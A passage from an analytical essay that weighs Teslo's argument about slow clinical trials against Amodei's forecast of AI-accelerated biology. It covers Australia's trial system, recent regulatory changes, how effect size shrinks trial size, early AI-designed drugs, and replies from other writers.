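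Teslo replies that trials can improve the odds of later drugs, but this is true only to the extent that researchers learn from their failures. If a company tests five drugs in turn, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 41%. If the lessons of each failure add ten percentage points to the next drug's chance of success, that figure rises to 85%.

A real trial may resemble either the first case or the second, depending on who runs it. Academic researchers who designed a treatment themselves tend to measure everything they can and publish it. A company with the fifteenth drug against a popular target may learn little and may not publish what it learns. Cheaper early trials would encourage both kinds of trial, so Teslo's reply works for the first kind, but her critics have a point about the second. Her earlier proposal that the FDA publish its rejection letters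 would help a little by letting other companies learn from drugs that failed late.

### Australia's system for early trials

Teslo thinks rules most heavily burden the studies researchers learn the most from. For example, early CAR-T studies often have to use facilities that meet the standards for mass-produced medicines, which can cost millions of dollars for a few patients. She would like the United States to copy Australia's approach.

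An Australian company sends its trial plan to a Human Research Ethics Committee, which reviews the science as well as the ethics. Once the committee approves, the company notifies the national regulator, which does not review the plan again. The regulator has two weeks to acknowledge the notice and usually takes less, according to Clinical Leader (2025). It can still inspect or stop a trial. The Institute for Progress adds that companies can meet their committee as often as weekly, that all hospitals use a common contract, and that Phase I trials are exempt from the manufacturing standards for commercial drugs.

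Changing a trial is also easier in Australia, where the company needs to ask only the ethics committee. This matters when the purpose is to learn. In the United States, an average of 260 days pass between spotting the need for a change and receiving the last approval, according to Tufts figures that the institute cites.

Teslo's proposal would make notification the normal route for most first trials of small-molecule drugs, but the FDA could still intervene in high-risk cases such as new gene therapies. CAR-T, her main example, would probably count as high-risk, so similar treatments might benefit least.

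Teslo writes, based on informal interviews with industry leaders, that Australian trials start about twice as fast as American ones. The institute, which also relied partly on interviews, estimates a smaller difference, with about 19 months from choosing a drug candidate to the first dose in Australia and 26.5 months in the United States. If the trial takes another 18 months, one full round of designing and testing takes about 37 months in Australia and 44 in the United States. Over ten years, that is 3.2 rounds instead of 2.7. The institute also estimates that Australian trials cost about 28% less, even before a 43.5% tax rebate for small companies, so companies could afford to test more drugs at once.

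On safety, the institute reports that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of a difference in outcomes. That is reassuring about ordinary risks but is weak evidence about very rare disasters. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure within hours of their first dose of an antibody called TGN1412, which had seemed safe in monkeys. The British regulator had approved that trial in advance, so a second review might not catch such a danger either.

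### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States has borrowed from Australia's approach without adopting its notification system. In 2026 the FDA clarified what manufacturing data it needs for a first trial in people, and said that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only those data. PharmExec (2026) cautioned that a saving of this size was a policy goal that had not yet been demonstrated.

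FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* explains that the FDA's pilot scheme for early trials mostly changes what happens before the 30-day review. The agency will still review every application and decide whether the trial may start. The Institute for Progress worries that the outside research institutions could add another layer of review, especially if they advise companies to submit more data than necessary. It wants Congress to let the FDA rely on those institutions' judgment and to exempt early trials from the manufacturing law that makes companies cautious.

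Britain changed its clinical trial rules with the Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025, which took effect on 28 April 2026. The regulations put into law a combined review, in which a company makes one application to both the regulator and the ethics committee. But a first trial in people still needs the British regulator's approval, so Britain, like the United States, has not made the change Teslo most wants.

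## Amodei's forecast and other answers to Teslo

Amodei published his forecast in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, more than a year before the interview that Teslo criticizes. In the essay, he gives a reason why better drugs might have faster trials. Teslo's distinction between success rate and time does not account for that reason.

### Why Amodei expects a century of progress in a decade

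Amodei's forecast covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He imagines a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things, rather than software that only analyses data. Critics who say AI cannot improve bad data are therefore thinking of a more limited tool, since his AI would collect better data.

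Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries, made about once a year. They are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, and he thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Because most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, AI systems could work on many at once.

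CRISPR also shows how long it can take to turn a discovery into a treatment. Researchers demonstrated the editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. If an AI had invented the tool in 1990, patients would probably have had the medicine much sooner, as Amodei argues, but still only after years of development and trials.

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to measure the benefit and regulators face a difficult judgment. Drugs that work very well get through the process faster. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says took nine months to win approval and should arguably have taken two. He thinks his forecast allows for a delay of about a year per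 drug, with many projects running in parallel and "a few tries" at each.

A lot depends on that year. If designing a drug and testing it each took a year, a team could make five attempts in a decade, learning from each one. If testing took seven years, the team could finish only one attempt, even if design were instant. Running a thousand projects in parallel would let researchers work on more diseases, but they would still finish only one attempt at each.

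Amodei concedes that experiments on people often take years and that studies of long-term outcomes can take decades. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year, because each experiment takes a minimum amount of time and researchers have to repeat them. He singles out ageing as a field that needs a faster way to get results, and hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will reduce the number of attempts in people.

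The COVID vaccines are an unusually favourable example. Infections were common and appeared within weeks, and governments paid for much of the work in advance. Pfizer's main trial was fast even though it enrolled about 43,000 people. It found 8 COVID-19 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The FDA also first authorized the vaccine for emergency use, and fully approved it in August 2021.

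### The quotation about one-year trials

Teslo quotes Amodei as telling Dwarkesh Patel that "clinical trials will be much faster … let's say, they will take one year." In the published transcript, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the two halves come from different people. Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied that he had made the same point in his essay, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then said "suppose it takes a year" while asking why Anthropic did not buy more computing power. Amodei answered that question without accepting or disputing the one-year figure.

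Teslo's quotation is wrong, but Amodei did write in 2024 about a one-year delay. He was referring to drugs that work very well, though, and explained that large effects make approval easier. Apart from a footnote about stopping trials early, Teslo does not discuss whether a drug with a large effect needs a shorter trial.

Later in the same interview, Amodei came close to her view. He worried that AI would find drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up", and wanted regulators to prepare for drugs whose benefits are obvious. He was less worried about rich countries than poor ones, because he thought regulators struggle to stop a good product when there is a lot of money in it. He also acknowledged that inventing a treatment does not get it to everyone, noting that polio persists in remote places 50 years after the vaccine.

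Amodei made the case for reform at greater length in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. He says drugs usually take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that drugs often fail or cause harm. He expects larger drug effects to allow smaller and cheaper trials, but writes that "without reforms, AI will simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to set standards now for using AI to predict toxicity and choose doses, so that companies can drop the older tests as soon as the new methods work. He also wants surrogate endpoints for ageing and brain diseases, and "synthetic control arms", which are comparison groups built from existing data so that trials need fewer volunteers.

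Amodei does not appear to have answered Teslo by name, but by June they agreed that the system needs reform and that surrogate endpoints are part of the solution. They still differ on where the missing knowledge will come from. Teslo wants many more small experiments in people, while most of Amodei's proposals would let companies do fewer. They also differ on how much time better drugs alone would save companies, which depends largely on effect size.

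### How a stronger drug shrinks a trial

Effect size is how much a drug changes the outcome. It is separate from the success rate, because a drug could be almost certain to work and still prevent only a few fractures.

When a trial counts events such as fractures, its size depends on the hazard ratio (HR), which is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that prevents a fifth of fractures has a hazard ratio of 0.8, and one that prevents half has a ratio of 0.5. Suppose researchers divide patients into two equal groups, use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of events they need is then approximately:

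events = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The 31.4 comes from 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold, 0.84 to the 80% chance and the 4 to the equal groups. So doubling the logarithm of the hazard ratio cuts the required number of events to a quarter.

The table applies the formula to an invented trial in which 2% of untreated patients have a fracture each year. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

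| Fractures prevented | Hazard ratio | Fractures needed | Person-years | Patients in a three-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 630 | 35,000 | 11,700 |
| 35% | 0.65 | 170 | 10,300 | 3,400 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 65 | 4,350 | 1,450 |

The first row resembles the osteoporosis trials Teslo describes, which have 10,000 to 16,000 patients. Testing a drug that prevented half of all fractures would take about an eighth as many person-years, so the company could run a much smaller trial or follow 4,350 patients for a single year. Amodei is right about this, and Teslo separates a drug's quality from the speed of its trial too sharply.

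A company can plan such a small trial only if it has good reason to expect a large effect. If the trial stopped at 65 fractures and the drug prevented 20% of fractures, it would have only about a 14% chance of detecting the benefit. A cautious company would therefore plan a large trial and check the results at set points, stopping early if the benefit was overwhelming. Stopping early saves time, but the company still has to raise the money and recruit the hospitals for the large trial. Good data from earlier studies in people would let it plan the small trial instead, so Teslo's learning trials would help here too.

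### What a stronger drug cannot speed up

The calculation assumes that the drug works from the first day. Suppose instead that it prevents no fractures in the first year and half of them in the second. Over two years, patients on the drug would have a quarter fewer fractures than the control group. Detecting that difference would take about 21,700 person-years, five times as many as for a drug that halves fractures immediately. A one-year trial would show no benefit. Many drugs for diseases that progress slowly would probably have a similar delay, especially if they prevent damage instead of repairing it.

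Strong new drugs also face Scannell's "better than the Beatles" problem. For example, an older drug might already prevent half of all fractures, leaving patients with a 1% risk each year. A new drug that prevented 60% would be better, but it would cut the risk on the older drug by only a fifth (a hazard ratio of 0.8). Because that difference is small and fractures would be rare in both groups, the trial would need about 70,000 person-years. Even if the new drug prevented 75% of fractures, the trial would need about 8,700 person-years, twice as many as a trial of the older drug against a placebo. If AI produced a series of excellent drugs for the same disease, each would make it harder to prove that the next one was better.

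Safety testing also limits how small and short trials can be. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should generally have taken the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of 100 people has a particular side effect within a year, the true risk could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rare harm takes as many people for a very effective drug as for a weak one.

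Such a drug could not go from its first human dose to approval in one year under this guideline, because the required exposure alone takes a year. The guideline does not require this for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases. Amodei's one-year timeline is therefore most plausible for a drug that quickly reverses a deadly disease with no good treatment, and least plausible for one that healthy people would take for decades to slow ageing.

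### AI-designed drugs in trials so far

Trial results published up to 2025 do not show that drugs designed with AI get through trials faster. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 80% to 90% of such drugs had succeeded in Phase I, well above the industry average. In Phase II the rate was about 40%, close to the average, though that figure comes from only a handful of trials. AI may be helping companies design molecules that people tolerate well, but the study gives no evidence that the drugs are more likely to work.

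Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is one of the clearest cases, because the company used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients in China, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The groups were small and the trial's main purpose was to check safety, so the result is encouraging but far from proof that the drug works. Although treatment lasted 12 weeks, the first results came more than a year after the first patient's dose in mid-2023, evidently because of the time needed to recruit patients and run the trial.

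Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by Takeda, has gone further. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning, so it is only partly an AI drug. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the pill had worked better than a placebo in two Phase III trials with about 1,800 patients in total. Researchers assessed patients' skin after 16 weeks, but the announcement came about two years after the trials started in late 2023. Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, an earlier drug against the same target, took slightly longer to get from the start of Phase III (August 2018) to its first results (November 2020).

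AI has also picked drugs that failed. Another company, Recursion, used it to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease that causes abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In a year-long Phase II trial with 62 patients, the drug was safe and brain scans showed hints of a benefit. Recursion abandoned the drug in 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit.

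These drugs are a poor test of Amodei's forecast because it is about much more capable AI. None had an effect as dramatic as those he expects, and their trials took as long as Teslo would predict for drugs with ordinary effects.

### Readers' replies to Teslo's essay

One reader on the Asimov Press site argued that Teslo was criticizing the wrong kind of AI. The reader said Amodei had in mind a system at least as capable as the best researchers, which would need no more data than they do and might invent much faster ways to test drugs, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. If such a test were a hundred times faster than a trial and its results were 99% certain to hold in people, the reader thought, trials might take only a couple of years.

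It would be hard to establish that the test is 99% accurate, because someone would have to compare its predictions with what happened to real patients. Even if the test made no mistakes, it would take about 300 predictions to be 95% confident that it was right at least 99% of the time. Researchers might not need new trials for this, because companies have already tested thousands of drugs in people and an AI could try to predict those results. But companies keep much of that data private, and success with old drugs would be weaker evidence about a drug that works in a completely new way.

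The same reader imagined a miracle drug for a chronic disease that made every patient perfectly healthy within months, and doubted that anyone would then insist on 15 years of studies. This argument is persuasive for patients who are already ill, since they and their doctors would see the recovery, but it does not apply to a drug meant to keep healthy people well.

Another commenter doubted that the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann would have been better at finding drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. Someone replied that von Neumann helped invent the computer, which has since helped scientists discover many drugs. That supports Amodei's claim that general-purpose tools drive progress, but the benefits to medicine took decades to arrive, and Amodei's forecast allows ten years at most.

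### Company habits and regulation

Other writers have taken up the same question without responding to Teslo's essay. Adam Kroetsch, in *Why clinical trials are inefficient. And why it matters*, agrees that trials are needlessly slow and expensive, but thinks companies' own habits are as much to blame as the rules. His main example is that companies send someone to each hospital to check every piece of data against the original records. A typical Phase III trial collects about three million data points, and Kroetsch estimates that checking them all accounts for 25% to 40% of the trial's cost. Companies still do this even though the FDA has advised against it for more than ten years.

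Kroetsch attributes this partly to fear. By the time a drug reaches Phase III, a company has spent so much that it has only one chance, and a manager would gladly add millions to the budget for a slightly lower risk of rejection. Companies also face little competition on the cost of trials, and the contractors who run many of them charge by the hour, so they have little reason to save time. Hospitals work for several companies at once, each with its own software and procedures. Large academic hospitals take more than eight months on average to prepare a site for a new trial, and a stronger drug would not shorten that.

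In a reply on the Asimov Press site, a writer who appears to be Teslo accepts that culture causes many of the problems but says that regulation produced the culture. Kroetsch partly agrees, because companies cannot be sure that an individual FDA reviewer will follow the agency's published advice. But his account of electronic records suggests that clearer rules are not enough. Hospitals and companies once worried that regulators would insist on paper. Regulators spent much of the 2010s issuing guidance on electronic data, but most trial sites still use paper because companies cannot agree on a common system.

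Industry leaders have told Kroetsch that trials could cost a tenth of what they do now. In *A vision for clinical trial abundance*, Kroetsch writes that the technology already exists, including software that finds suitable patients in health records and collects trial data during ordinary care. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes one company, Formation Bio, that is using AI to speed up trials. Kroetsch thinks the hard part is getting thousands of hospitals and companies to adopt the same methods. The National Academy of Medicine held meetings on reforming trials in 2010 and 2020, and participants named many of the same problems both times. Kroetsch suggests that costs might fall gradually over 10 to 20 years, which would be too slow for Amodei's forecast.

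Fight Aging!'s *The Clinical Trial Abundance Proposals Seem Too Little* responds to Teslo's wider project, not to her essay on AI. The website, which campaigns for treatments for ageing, agrees that regulation wastes money. It estimates that a company in the United States or Europe needs $30 million to $40 million to get from successful laboratory work to the end of Phase I. But it argues that large drug companies benefit from expensive rules, which keep out smaller rivals, and that attempts to change the system from within usually fail. It would prefer a cheaper, competing system outside the FDA's control, built on clinics that already treat medical tourists.

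Such clinics could make early studies cheaper, and competition might push regulators to improve. The clinics would be less useful for the long trials that ageing research needs, because those trials have to wait for deaths or disabilities to occur, however light the rules are. Patients would also need some assurance that the clinics were running proper comparisons and reporting their failures, which is much of what regulators now provide.

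Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs and advises regulators, propose a way to decide which trials to keep. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), they argue that the FDA should say what uncertainty each required test is meant to resolve, and accept any reliable method that resolves it. For a close copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparisons may already show whether it works, so another trial to test that adds little. They think only a real trial will do for an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target never tested in people. They would also require companies to check AI models against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models.

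Their rule would let Amodei's simulations replace trials wherever the simulations had proved reliable. But it would help least with drugs that have new mechanisms, where he expects some of the largest gains, because nobody would yet have the patient data needed to check the simulations.
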